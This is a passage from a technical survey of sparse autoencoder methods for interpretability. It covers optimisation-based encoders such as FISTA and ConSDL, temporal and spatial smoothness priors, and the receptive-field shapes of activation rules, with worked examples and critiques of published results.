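where the columns of W are the atoms. This is the familiar reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, but now the code is the only unknown. The algorithm works as follows.

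1. Set the code f and a working copy g to zero, and set a counter t to 1. Choose a step size η of 1/s², where s is the most that W can stretch a vector of length 1.
2. Compute the residual, the part of the activation that the working copy leaves unexplained: r = x − β − Wg.
3. Read the residual along every atom, and add η times each reading to the corresponding coefficient in g.
4. Subtract ηλ from every coefficient and set negative results to zero. This is the new code.
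5. Move the working copy slightly further in the direction the code has just moved: g = f_new + ((t − 1)/t′)(f_new − f_old), where t′ = (1 + √(1 + 4t²))/2. Replace t with t′ and return to step 2.

Step 5 only speeds up the optimisation. The first round computes ReLU(ηWᵀ(x − β) − ηλ), which is what an ordinary ReLU encoder computes when it shares its weights with the decoder. Later rounds correct the errors in this first result.

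In the three-direction example, suppose features 1 and 2 are active with strength 1 and the penalty is negligible. With a step size of 2/3, the first round returns (0.33, 0.33, 0). Even without the speed-up in step 5, each further round removes a third of the remaining error, so the code is (0.56, 0.56, 0) after two rounds and (0.98, 0.98, 0) after ten. The same procedure works for any other pair.

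With a fixed dictionary, this problem is convex, so the solver reaches the same minimum from any starting code. This doesn't hold when the dictionary is also unknown, as in classical dictionary learning.

### Four encoders on 16 features

O'Neill and colleagues planted 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time and a little noise, and compared four ways of producing codes:

- the usual single-layer encoder
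- an encoder with one or more hidden layers
- sparse coding, which has no encoder and optimises the codes during training as well as afterwards
- an ordinary autoencoder whose encoder is replaced by a solver after training

O'Neill and colleagues ran the comparison with the true codes given, with the true dictionary given, and with neither. The version with known codes tests the encoder most directly, because it trains only the two learned encoders, with the true codes as targets, and so rules out errors from a poor dictionary. The encoders with a hidden layer consistently beat the single-layer one, and wider hidden layers did better, up to 1,024 units. The single layer was therefore limiting the accuracy of the codes. They report that better encoders bring substantial gains for little extra computation.

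The data exaggerate the problem somewhat. Three features active in eight dimensions interfere much more than they would in a wide layer, and the data don't quite satisfy the counting rule. The planted strengths can also be negative. Sparse coding as the paper defines it can return negative coefficients, but a ReLU encoder can't, so some of the difference between them may not come from iteration.

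### Testing on combinations missing from training

Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that the amortisation gap matters most when features appear in unfamiliar combinations. An encoder learns from the combinations in its training data, while a solver uses only the activation and the dictionary.

To test this, they left some combinations of features (which they call concepts) out of training. They divided the concepts into two halves. When concept 1 was active, the other concepts active with it all came from the first half in the training data and from the second half in the test data. A simple classifier then used the codes to predict whether the strength of concept 1 was above 0.5. An encoder that had learned to recognise concept 1 partly by the concepts that usually appeared with it would do badly on the new combinations.

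In a small demonstration with three concepts in two dimensions, the training data paired concept 1 with 2 and 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3. The autoencoder failed on the missing pair even when it was trained with the true codes as targets. Adding a hidden layer with 256 units made its codes almost perfect on the pairs in the training data, but for the missing pair it still returned codes belonging to those pairs. The hidden layers that helped in the comparison by O'Neill and colleagues may therefore not help with new combinations.

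The main experiment varied the number of concepts from 50 to 10,000, with ten active at a time and strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. FISTA with the true dictionary did well at every size, with an accuracy of about 0.97 on the held-out combinations. The paper gives FISTA's code recovery as at least 0.95 in the results but at least 0.83 in the conclusion. So the activations contained enough information for a standard algorithm to recover the codes.

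Without the true dictionary, results were much worse. With up to 500 concepts, classical dictionary learning with FISTA beat a linear classifier trained on the raw activations, by 0.92 to 0.83, but its code recovery fell to about 0.3 at 10,000 concepts. It did about equally well on familiar and new combinations, so the poor recovery was due to the learned dictionary.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then replaced the encoders of trained autoencoders with FISTA and kept the dictionaries fixed. This barely improved code recovery, which was mostly between 0.15 and 0.4 with either the encoder or FISTA, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for classical dictionary learning where it worked. Changing the penalty strength over three orders of magnitude brought modest gains at best. They conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck and the encoder is a secondary problem.

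At 5,000 concepts the evidence for this is strong. The learned atoms had an average cosine of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the planted ones, and no solver could recover much with such a dictionary. TopK activated the right number of latents per input, ten, but only 3% of them were correct.

The conclusion holds less well for TopK on small problems. With 100 concepts, its learned atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the planted ones. Running FISTA on that dictionary gave a code recovery of 0.87 on new combinations, while TopK's own encoder levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45 even on familiar ones. Here the encoder seems to have been the main problem.

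Choi and colleagues' results fit the same pattern. When TopK had found nearly all of 3,072 features, replacing its encoder with FISTA raised code recovery from 0.862 to 0.947. With 9,216 features, TopK's dictionary was almost entirely wrong, and code recovery stayed at 0.048 after the replacement. Whether the encoder or the dictionary limits recovery therefore depends on how good the dictionary already is.

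### Using the solver during training

A poor encoder might also be one cause of a poor dictionary, since the codes determine how training changes each atom. Choi and colleagues therefore use a solver throughout training. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), repeats five steps:

1. Take a batch of activations and find their codes by running FISTA with the current dictionary.
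2. Refit the strengths. Keep the same active atoms, but adjust their coefficients to minimise the reconstruction error without the L1 penalty. Coefficients still can't be negative.
3. For each active atom, find the most similar other atom active on the same input. If their cosine is above a set margin, mark the pair for a penalty.
4. Hold the codes fixed, and change the atoms and the bias slightly to reduce the reconstruction error and the similarity penalty.
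5. Rescale every atom to length 1.

Refitting corrects the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes, so the atoms don't have to adjust to codes that are systematically too small. The similarity penalty applies only to atoms that are active together, so the dictionary can still contain similar directions for concepts that appear on different inputs.

Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL and six kinds of autoencoder in 16 settings, all with 768 dimensions. They planted 3,072, 6,144, 9,216 or 12,288 features, and made each feature's probability of being active proportional to its rank raised to the power −β, with β set to 0, 0.5, 0.7 or 1. When β is 0, all features are equally common. When β is 1, by a simple calculation, the six or so most common features are active on every input, while the rarest of 12,288 is active on about one input in 2,000.

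The table gives dictionary recovery in six of these settings. By a rough estimate, random atoms would score about 0.14 in the widest one.

| Planted features | β | ReLU with L1 | TopK | Matching pursuit | ConSDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 6,144 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 9,216 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| 12,288 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
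| 3,072 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 12,288 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.92 |

With equal firing rates, TopK fell from 0.982 at the smallest size to 0.181 at the largest, which is barely above chance. ConSDL's dictionary recovery was at least 0.92 and its code recovery at least 0.90 in all 16 settings.

Matching pursuit also chooses its atoms in several steps, but it collapsed between 6,144 and 9,216 features, so iteration alone isn't enough. One difference is that FISTA adjusts all the coefficients in every round, while matching pursuit can't reduce a coefficient that is too large. Suppose two active features have strengths of 1 and 0.8 and a cosine of 0.3. Matching pursuit gives the stronger feature a coefficient of 1.24, because part of the weaker feature lies along the same direction. It then gives the weaker feature 0.73, whereas FISTA would correct both coefficients.

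The autoencoders might do better with different training. At the largest size with equal rates, TopK explained only 40% of the variance, compared with 82% for ConSDL. So TopK hadn't found a wrong dictionary that reconstructed the data well. It had simply failed to reduce its loss. Choi and colleagues trained every method on five passes through a million activations, usually with the same learning rate, while the autoencoders on SynthSAEBench saw 200 million. Vafaii and colleagues greatly improved three architectures on that benchmark by retuning them. ConSDL, in contrast, had its penalty and number of refitting rounds chosen separately for each setting. (Choi and colleagues also chose the ReLU penalty separately, and gave TopK the best of three values of k.)

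ConSDL's scores also don't reflect how many extra latents it used. At β = 1, it used 103 to 128 latents per input, although only about 50 features were present. The extra coefficients are presumably small, since the correlations remained high.

Features activate independently in all 16 settings, so the results give little evidence about absorption. Refitting might reduce absorption. In the earlier parent and child example, refitted codes reconstruct the data perfectly with the planted atoms, so the reconstruction error would no longer push the atoms towards the absorbed solution. But the absorbed dictionary also reconstructs the data perfectly, so training could still converge to it.

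### Why one method failed at 10,000 features and the other didn't

Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that dictionary learning with FISTA broke down at 10,000 concepts, but Choi and colleagues found that a similar method worked at 12,288. Their experiments differed in several ways.

| | Barin-Pacela and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest number of features | 10,000 | 12,288 |
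| Active per input | 10 | 60 on average |
| Training activations | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Appearances per feature at that size | About 5 | About 4,900 with equal rates |
| Feature strengths | Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Nearly all above 0.5 |
| Refitting and similarity penalty | No | Yes |

The amount of data is probably the most important difference. At the largest size, Barin-Pacela and colleagues had twice as many atoms as training activations. A dictionary that large could store every activation as its own atom and reconstruct each one with a single active latent, without learning any concepts. No method could be expected to recover 10,000 directions well from about five noisy examples of each.

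Their own results support this explanation. In a separate test with 100 concepts, classical dictionary learning had a code recovery of about 0.5 with 100 activations, where each concept appeared about 10 times, and 0.98 with 1,000 activations, where each appeared about 100 times. In the main experiment, each concept appeared about 100 times when there were 500 concepts, the most for which they report that dictionary learning succeeded, but only 10 times when there were 5,000.

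More data didn't fix the autoencoders' low scores in the 100-concept test, however. TopK and ReLU stayed between 0.35 and 0.45 even with 100,000 activations, and JumpReLU fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. A method that gets worse with more data probably has a training problem, so the JumpReLU result is weak evidence about what such an encoder can do.

The strength of the active concepts also matters. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' data, half of the active concepts had strengths below 0.5, and the weakest were almost impossible to distinguish from inactive ones. Choi and colleagues' data contain hardly any weak ones.

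The changes to the algorithm may also have been necessary. Choi and colleagues tried Barin-Pacela and colleagues' method on their own data but couldn't get stable results. They also tested their additions separately on activations from Pythia-160M, using 12,288 atoms. Without refitting or the similarity penalty, 9,767 atoms were dead and the dictionary explained 69% of the variance. Refitting alone left no dead atoms and raised explained variance to 92%, but 3,191 atoms were duplicates. Adding the similarity penalty removed the duplicates.

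No experiment on planted data has separated the two explanations, so the failure at 10,000 concepts doesn't yet show that dictionary learning with a solver stops working at scale. The simplest test would be to run ConSDL on 5,000 activations, and on a million activations with refitting turned off.

### Building a few rounds into the encoder

An unrolled encoder is a compromise between a single pass and a full solver. It runs a fixed number of solver rounds as layers of a network, and training adjusts the weights or step sizes in each round. Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe an early version from 2010, LISTA, which needs 10 to 20 layers to match the quality FISTA reaches in more than 100 rounds.

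Vompa applies the idea to TopK autoencoders. The encoder makes a first estimate of the coefficients as usual. Each further round computes the residual, uses it to correct the coefficients with a learned step size, and keeps only the k largest. With no extra rounds, this is an ordinary TopK encoder. Vompa tested up to 32 rounds and reports that refinement recovers features that a linear readout can't. The number of rounds doesn't depend on k, whereas matching pursuit needs at least one step for every active latent.

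The best procedure also depends on how much the features vary in strength. Vompa found that subtracting one feature at a time works better on language models, where a few coefficients are much larger than the rest. The difference between the methods was smaller on image models, whose coefficients are more even. This makes sense because removing a very strong feature first also removes most of the interference.

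More rounds aren't always better, as the correction steps on SynthSAEBench showed. An unrolled encoder also learns from its training data, so it could still rely on which features usually appear together. Testing it on combinations of features held out from training would show whether a few rounds are enough to prevent this.

### Computing cost and results on real models

Choi and colleagues measured computation time on an Nvidia H100 processor, using activations from Pythia-160M and 12,288 atoms. The times are in microseconds per activation and don't include running the language model.

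| Method | Training | Finding codes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| TopK | 1.05 | 0.37 |
| Matching pursuit | 7.14 | 31.06 |
| ConSDL | 10.45 | 8.22 |

Training on 500 million activations would take about nine minutes with TopK and nearly an hour and a half with ConSDL. FISTA accounts for most of the difference. A tenfold increase in training time is practical at this size, but might not be for a dictionary with 16 million atoms. Choi and colleagues didn't test ConSDL on models with billions of parameters.

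The tests on real activations compared runs with different seeds on two image models and two small language models. ConSDL's dictionaries had an average agreement of 0.84, slightly above matching pursuit's 0.82. Its lead was larger for codes, where it averaged 0.78 and the next best method, TopK, averaged 0.69. On Pythia-160M, though, its codes were only slightly more consistent than those of a plain ReLU autoencoder.

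Agreement between runs can be misleading even when features are independent. In the synthetic settings with β = 1, matching-pursuit runs agreed with each other at about 0.6 but matched the planted features at only about 0.2, because they had learned many of the same wrong directions. ConSDL's results on planted data make its agreement between runs on real models more encouraging.

ConSDL also splits broad concepts into narrower ones. A ReLU autoencoder trained on the image model CLIP had one latent for beer bottles, while ConSDL had several similar atoms, for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Choi and colleagues see these as finer concepts. They may be, but the same pattern would appear if the dictionary had more atoms than it needed and split one feature across several of them.

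So far, optimising codes for each input has brought little practical benefit. ConSDL's latents detect known concepts about as well as those of the better autoencoders. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained simple classifiers on codes for Gemma-2-2B's activations on eight text datasets. Average accuracy was 95.8% with FISTA codes, 94.6% with TopK codes and 95.6% with the raw activations. These tests used familiar kinds of text. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that holds out combinations of concepts in natural language, the setting where their theory predicts a solver would help most.

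## Assuming that concepts persist across neighbouring words or image patches

A solver can find a better code than a single encoder pass, but it still works on one activation at a time. In real data, neighbouring activations often share features. A paragraph about tax law stays on that subject for many words, and a lawn covers many neighbouring patches, the small squares into which a vision model divides an image. When it is unclear whether a feature is present at one position, the surrounding positions may settle it. To use them, an autoencoder needs an inductive bias towards features that persist across positions, meaning an assumption in its architecture or loss that favours such solutions over others that fit equally well.

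### The assumption inside the usual loss

Suppose an activation x is Dc plus normally distributed noise with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the most probable code is the one that minimises

‖x − Dc‖²/(2σ²) − log p(c)

where p(c), the prior, is the probability of the code before anyone has seen the activation. If the prior density of each strength falls off as exp(−λc), the second term is λ times the sum of the strengths, plus a constant. That is the L1 penalty, so an autoencoder with this penalty is looking for the most probable code under that prior.

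The loss for a whole text or image is the sum of the penalties at every position. Adding log-probabilities multiplies the probabilities, so the implied prior is p(c₁)p(c₂)p(c₃)…, which treats the codes at different positions as independent. *Priors in Time* derives this for ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders. With TopK, for example, every set of k latents is equally likely at each word, whichever latents were active at the previous word. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to images in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* and note that shuffling an image's patches doesn't change the loss.

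A latent can still fire on many words in a row under this prior, because clear readings outweigh the prior. The prior matters when the evidence is weak or when several codes fit about equally well, which is common in superposition.

Real activations depend on their neighbours. *Priors in Time* found that activations at the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance of a language model's activation. By comparison, 500 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space would capture only about 22%.

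### What coupling the neighbours does

Take a concept that is present at five neighbouring patches, with noisy readings y of 1.2, 0.3, 1.1, 0.8 and 1.0, and a threshold of 0.5. A smoothness term charges for differences between neighbours, so the strengths z now minimise

½ Σ(zᵢ − yᵢ)² + (μ/2) Σ(zᵢ − zᵢ₊₁)²

The table shows the result for μ = 1 before thresholding, along with the corresponding result for an event that really occupies only the middle patch.

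| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Patch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting concept, readings | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Lasting concept, smoothed | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| One-patch event, readings | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One-patch event, smoothed | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Smoothing keeps the second patch of the lasting concept, which is lost when each patch is coded separately. But smoothing also spreads the one-patch event over neighbouring patches, so it falls below the threshold and is lost. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would keep the event, but it would then appear at three patches instead of one.

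If the noise is independent between patches, smoothing reduces its standard deviation at the middle patch to 54% of what it was. A concept present at all five patches keeps its full strength there, so its signal-to-noise ratio almost doubles. The one-patch event keeps only 45% of its strength, so its signal-to-noise ratio falls slightly.

However, much of the noise in superposition is interference from other features. If those features also persist, so does their interference, and averaging over neighbours won't remove it.

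A smoothness penalty could also work against absorption. Suppose a parent feature is active at all five patches and its child only at the middle one, both with strength 1. Under absorption, the parent's latent is inactive at the middle patch. This lowers the sum of the coefficients from 6 to 5.41 but raises the sum of the squared differences between neighbours from 2 to 6. With an L1 weight of λ and a smoothness weight of μ, the planted dictionary has the lower loss once μ is above about 0.3λ. The required μ grows with the number of patches the child covers, because absorption lowers the L1 penalty at every shared patch but raises the smoothness penalty only at the borders of the child's region.

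### Separate codes for lasting and local features

Mencattini and colleagues try to avoid the blurring by giving each patch two codes, a smooth code s for what it shares with its neighbours and a local code r for everything else. The activation is the sum of both. Besides an L1 penalty on each code, their prior contributes

(μ/2) [ Σ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² + κ Σ‖rᵢ‖² − Σ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖² ]

where the differences run over pairs of neighbouring patches. The first sum rewards agreement between smooth codes. The last rewards contrast between local codes, and the term with κ stops that reward from growing without limit.

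On a 16 × 16 grid where each patch has up to four neighbours, κ is about 7.9. Leaving out the factor μ/2, an isolated activation of strength 1 then costs 4 in the smooth code and 3.9 in the local one, which is hardly a difference. In the interior of a large region, the same activation costs nothing per patch in the smooth code and 7.9 in the local one. So the local penalty mainly pushes lasting features out of the local code. (In their synthetic tests, the group gave it a third of the smooth penalty's weight, which does make isolated events cheaper there.)

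Their autoencoder, SPATIAL-SAE, computes the two codes as follows.

1. Collect the activations of a patch's neighbours, leaving out the patch itself.
2. Combine them with an attention layer, which weights each neighbour by how well it matches their average, and apply the activation rule. This gives the smooth code.
3. Subtract the smooth code's reconstruction from the patch's own activation, and encode what is left. This gives the local code.
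4. Add the two reconstructions together.

Each code has its own part of the dictionary, and the scheme works with any of the four usual activation rules.

### The test on planted features

To measure recovery, Mencattini and colleagues planted 256 random directions in 32 dimensions and generated images of 16 × 16 patches. Nine smooth features and four local ones were active somewhere in each image.

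For a smooth feature, they drew random noise at every patch, spread it over the grid, set negative values to zero and kept the strongest part. For a local feature, they picked a random centre and let the strength fall to zero at a set radius, using only alternate patches in a chessboard pattern. They then added a little noise to the activations. In the default setting, about four features were active per patch. By the counting rule, this needs about 33 dimensions, so the codes were only just recoverable.

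The group deliberately didn't sample from its own prior, since that would give an autoencoder built on the prior an obvious advantage. But the procedure departs from the prior less than this suggests, because the spreading step solves exactly the smoothing problem in the worked example, with a parameter τ in place of μ. A chessboard is also close to the pattern that the local penalty favours most, which real edges and small objects don't resemble.

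The main experiment covered 60 settings: five values of τ from 4 to 64, four sizes for the smooth regions and three radii for the local features. Five seeds per setting gave 300 comparisons between SPATIAL-SAE and an ordinary autoencoder for each activation rule. Both autoencoders had 128 latents, half the number of planted features. The table shows how often SPATIAL-SAE did better.

| Activation rule | Dictionary recovery | F1 | Explained variance |
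|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BatchTopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ReLU | 85.7% | 85.0% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |

These figures overstate what the prior achieves. In the synthetic tests, SPATIAL-SAE received the smooth and local parts of each activation separately, while the ordinary autoencoder received only their sum. Nobody could supply that separation for a real model, and it accounts for much of the advantage. In a wider set of 159 settings with TopK, a two-code autoencoder without any smoothness penalty had a higher F1 than the ordinary one 98% of the time.

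The fair test of the prior compares two-code autoencoders with and without the penalty. Across the 60 settings, the penalty always raised F1, by up to 6.9 percentage points at the best strength. The gain is consistent but much smaller than a 100% win rate might suggest, because a win rate counts improvements of any size.

JumpReLU's better reconstruction is odd, because an extra penalty should normally make reconstruction worse. Either the separated inputs made the task easier, or the ordinary JumpReLU runs hadn't trained well, a problem seen before in this literature.

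### The cost on real images

On real activations, SPATIAL-SAE has to infer the two parts. Mencattini and colleagues trained it on DINOv2's activations for photographs in which people had labelled regions such as grass and ceiling. For each class, they divided the F1 of the best single latent by that of a classifier trained on the labels.

With TopK and 16 active latents, this score rose from 57.5% to 65.4%, but explained variance fell from 70.4% to 52.4%. The paper calls this loss modest, which understates a drop of 18 points. An ordinary autoencoder with only eight active latents explained 61.1% of the variance but scored 58.0% on the labelled classes, so greater sparsity alone wouldn't have produced the gain.

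The test somewhat favours smooth codes because the labelled regions are continuous. At the penalty strength the group chose, using a separate local code raised the score by another 6.1 points on average over a single code with the same smoothness penalty throughout. This supports the idea that short-lived features need a separate code.

### Three methods for language

Persistence is harder to assume in text, because grammar and spelling change from word to word while the topic stays the same. The three methods below therefore treat lasting and short-lived information differently. Their main experiments use only real activations, so they do not measure recovery of planted features.

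*Priors in Time* introduces Temporal Feature Analysis, which uses an attention layer to predict part of each activation from earlier tokens and encodes the rest with an ordinary sparse code. Only this second, "novel" part keeps the independence assumption. On web text, the method explained 79% of the variance of Gemma-2-2B's activations, the same as BatchTopK. The predicted code had a similarity of 0.75 to the slowly changing part of the activations, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for ordinary codes. This is weak evidence that the predicted code recovers features, because an average over many past tokens changes slowly whatever it contains. The predicted code also has no sparsity limit. On web text, it made up about 80% of the reconstruction's norm but explained only 17% of the variance by itself, so much of it may be a nearly constant offset.

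*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) keeps the whole code sparse. It reserves 20% of the latents for high-level features, and these latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, as in a Matryoshka autoencoder. An extra loss term is lower when their codes are similar on adjacent tokens of one text and different on tokens from different texts. Without the second condition, a constant code would minimise this term. If a batch has two texts, and a token's code has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the previous token's code and 0.1 with the code from the other text, the term for that token is log(1 + e^(0.1 − 0.9)), or 0.37. A constant code would give log 2, or 0.69.

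In tests on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, Bhalla and colleagues found that the high-level latents predicted the subject of a text better than ordinary latents did, with little or no loss on parts of speech. But the experimenter must choose the number of high-level latents in advance.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, learn a separate timescale for every latent instead. Each latent has a state h, which it updates from its current activation a:

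h_new = λh_old + (1 − λ)a

Here λ is a learned number between 0 and 0.999, not a penalty. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the states. At λ = 0, the state is just the current activation, as in an ordinary autoencoder. At λ = 0.9, a single activation of strength 1 leaves a state of 0.1, which halves about every 6.6 tokens. At λ = 0.999, the state takes about 690 tokens to halve, longer than the 256-token sequences used in training.

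Luo and colleagues also checked that persistence depends on the text, not just on the model. When they joined sentences from unrelated documents, the signal along a latent's direction faded faster than in natural documents. Past activations helped reconstruct later ones only when the past activations came from the true context.

The table gives their results for 16,384 latents. "Change" measures how much the codes vary between tokens, so lower values mean smoother codes. For Temporal SAEs, the slow latents are the reserved 20% and the fast latents are the other 80%. For Persistent SAEs, the slow latents are the 1% with the highest λ and the fast latents are the half with the lowest λ.

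| Model and method | Explained variance | Latents in use | Change, slow latents | Change, fast latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 0.94 | 91% | – | – |
| Pythia-160M, Temporal | 0.93 | 79% | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-160M, Persistent | 0.93 | 96% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 0.73 | 92% | – | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, Temporal | 0.70 | 75% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Persistent | 0.73 | 91% | 0.03 | 0.18 |

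On Pythia-160M, the latents that the Temporal SAE reserves for slow features changed more between tokens than its other latents, the opposite of what their training should produce. The result comes from a competing group's runs, but it suggests that labelling latents as slow doesn't guarantee that they change slowly.

The Persistent SAE's slow latents are smooth partly because their states are running averages. Better evidence that they capture persistent concepts is that they predicted the current subject nearly as well as latents chosen using subject labels. They were harder to interpret individually, scoring 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B against 0.89 for the fast latents.

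### Using the order of activations to identify features

The order of the data can also help identify the true feature directions. Take two uncorrelated features of equal variance, one with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring positions and the other with 0.2. In shuffled data, the diagonals between them (their sum and difference) may look as good as the features themselves. In ordered data, each diagonal's value has a correlation of 0.35 with the other's at the next position, while the true features have no such correlation with each other. This difference disappears if both features persist equally.

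Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, build a more general version of this idea into a linear model:

zₜ = B₁zₜ₋₁ + B₂zₜ₋₂ + … + Mzₜ + noise

The matrices B describe how features at earlier positions affect those at the current position, and M describes effects within one position. Features don't have to persist across neighbouring positions. For example, a feature for "appeals" in a legal text can make one for "affirmed" more likely later on, even if neither lasts long. The group proves that data generated this way determine the features, up to order and scale, if the effects are sparse enough and the features vary enough with their past. Training therefore penalises the sizes of the entries in B and M.

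Song, Sun and colleagues tested their method on planted features. Code recovery stayed around 0.9 as the number of dimensions rose from 128 to 1,024, with 50 million training samples each time. Earlier methods with similar guarantees ran out of memory at 200 dimensions or fewer. But the theory assumes that the activation determines every feature exactly through an invertible linear map, which rules out superposition. The result is therefore good evidence that the method scales, but little evidence about whether it recovers overlapping features.

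The autoencoder for Pythia-160M had 3,072 latents for 768 dimensions, which is outside the conditions of the proof. Its latents detected known concepts with an accuracy of 0.674, higher than a ReLU autoencoder's 0.656 but lower than TopK's 0.714.

### When the assumption helps and when it harms

A smoothness penalty should help most when features last for several positions, the noise is independent at each position, and short-lived features have a separate code. Even then, too strong a penalty makes recovery worse. When Mencattini and colleagues varied the number of dimensions, the sparsity and the dictionary size on their smooth synthetic data, the strongest penalty gave a lower F1 than no penalty in a third of the settings. On real images, raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the score on labelled classes by a median of 43 points, while their measure of how well codes match the regions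 in an image rose by 16 points. A smoothness score can therefore improve even as feature recovery gets worse.

The synthetic tests never included data without smoothness (τ = 0), where a feature is no more likely to appear next to itself than anywhere else. The smallest value tested was τ = 4, at which patterns extend over about two patches by a rough estimate. SPATIAL-SAE computes its smooth code only from a patch's neighbours, which at τ = 0 would contain no information about which features are present in the patch. On real images, the chosen TopK version gave this code 14 of the 16 active latents and 2,688 of the 3,072 atoms. With the same split on data without smoothness, most of the model's capacity would go to a code that has no information about the patch's features.

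The language methods would probably fail in different ways. A Persistent SAE can learn a λ near zero for every latent and become an ordinary autoencoder. A Temporal SAE would still reserve a fifth of its latents for features that don't exist. In Temporal Feature Analysis, the novel part could take over the reconstruction. This happened in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where *Priors in Time* suggests that ordinary autoencoders may have the better assumption. An experiment could test these predictions by planting features with a range of lifespans, some lasting only a single position, and then repeating the training with the positions shuffled.

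## What shapes of concept an encoder can detect

A sparse autoencoder's activation rule builds in an assumption about the shape of the regions where a single latent can fire, just as a smoothness penalty builds in one about neighbouring activations. If the activations that contain a concept fill a region of some other shape, no amount of training will make a single latent fire on all of them and on nothing else.

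### Encoders as projections

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out these regions for ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK. An encoder first computes a score for each latent as a linear function of the activation. The activation rule then projects the list of scores, meaning it replaces the list with the nearest one in some permitted set. For ReLU, the permitted lists are those without negative numbers, and for TopK they are those with at most k nonzero entries. If the scores are (2, 1, −0.5), the code is (2, 1, 0) under ReLU and (2, 0, 0) under TopK with k = 1. JumpReLU is the sum of a shifted ReLU and an on–off step rather than a single projection. The step projects onto lists of zeros and ones.

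A latent's receptive field is the region of activation space where it fires. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires when a linear score exceeds a threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The latent can therefore isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others.

TopK keeps only the k largest scores. In the version that Hindupur and colleagues analyse, making an activation ten times as long multiplies every score by ten and leaves their order unchanged. The receptive fields are therefore wedges that spread out from a single point, so they can separate concepts by direction but not by length.

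That version has no separate bias for each latent. With such biases, TopK could also separate concepts by distance, because the point w closest to an activation x is the one with the largest w·x − ‖w‖²/2, which is a linear score plus a bias. The limitation therefore comes from the missing biases, not from keeping the k largest scores.

### Two tests with clusters

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on data in which each concept was a cluster of activations and exactly one concept was present at a time. The first data set had six round clusters in a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin, with centres alternately at distances 1 and 3 from it.

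The three far centres form a triangle that contains the three near ones, so any flat boundary with a near centre on its firing side also has at least one far centre on that side. A latent that fires on one near cluster and one far cluster has 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 0.67. If it also fires on a second far cluster, F1 drops to 0.5.

The autoencoders had 128 latents. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on a far cluster but never more than 0.5 on a near one, although a flat boundary can score higher than that. TopK latents did fairly poorly on both. All the autoencoders had similar reconstruction errors, so reconstruction error was a poor guide to which concepts they could detect.

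The result for TopK is more likely due to the choice of k than to its wedges. The six clusters lie in six different directions, so wedges could separate them almost perfectly. But k was at least 4, even though two numbers are enough to describe any point in a plane.

A companion post, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), says that a latent will never activate for a concept outside the bounds its encoder assumes. The problem was milder in the experiment, where ReLU latents fired on the near clusters but also on others.

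The second data set had five clusters in 128 dimensions. The clusters had about the same total variance but spread equally in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions, respectively. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of directions. This is expected, because any fixed set of 32 perpendicular atoms explains only 32/62, or 52%, of the variance of a cluster that spreads equally in 62 directions. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the wider clusters and explained over 80% of the variance in nearly all of them.

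Hindupur and colleagues didn't test BatchTopK, which might do much better than TopK here. The experiment also measures reconstruction, not dictionary recovery. A cluster that spreads equally in 62 directions has no special directions to recover, only the 62-dimensional space it occupies.

### An encoder that measures distance

Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder called SpaDE, short for Sparsemax Distance Encoder, to handle both data sets. Each latent has a prototype, which is a point in activation space, and its score depends on how far the activation is from that point:

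f = Sparsemax(−λ‖x − w₁‖², −λ‖x − w₂‖², …)

Sparsemax projects the scores onto the set of lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. It subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero. The amount is whatever makes the remaining scores add up to 1.

If an activation's squared distances from three prototypes are 0.2, 0.5 and 2, the code is (0.65, 0.35, 0) with λ = 1 and (1, 0, 0) with λ = 4. A larger λ makes codes sparser, and for a fixed λ the number of active latents can vary between inputs. SpaDE learns λ during training. An extra loss term, the sum of each coefficient times the squared distance to its prototype, pulls active prototypes towards the data.

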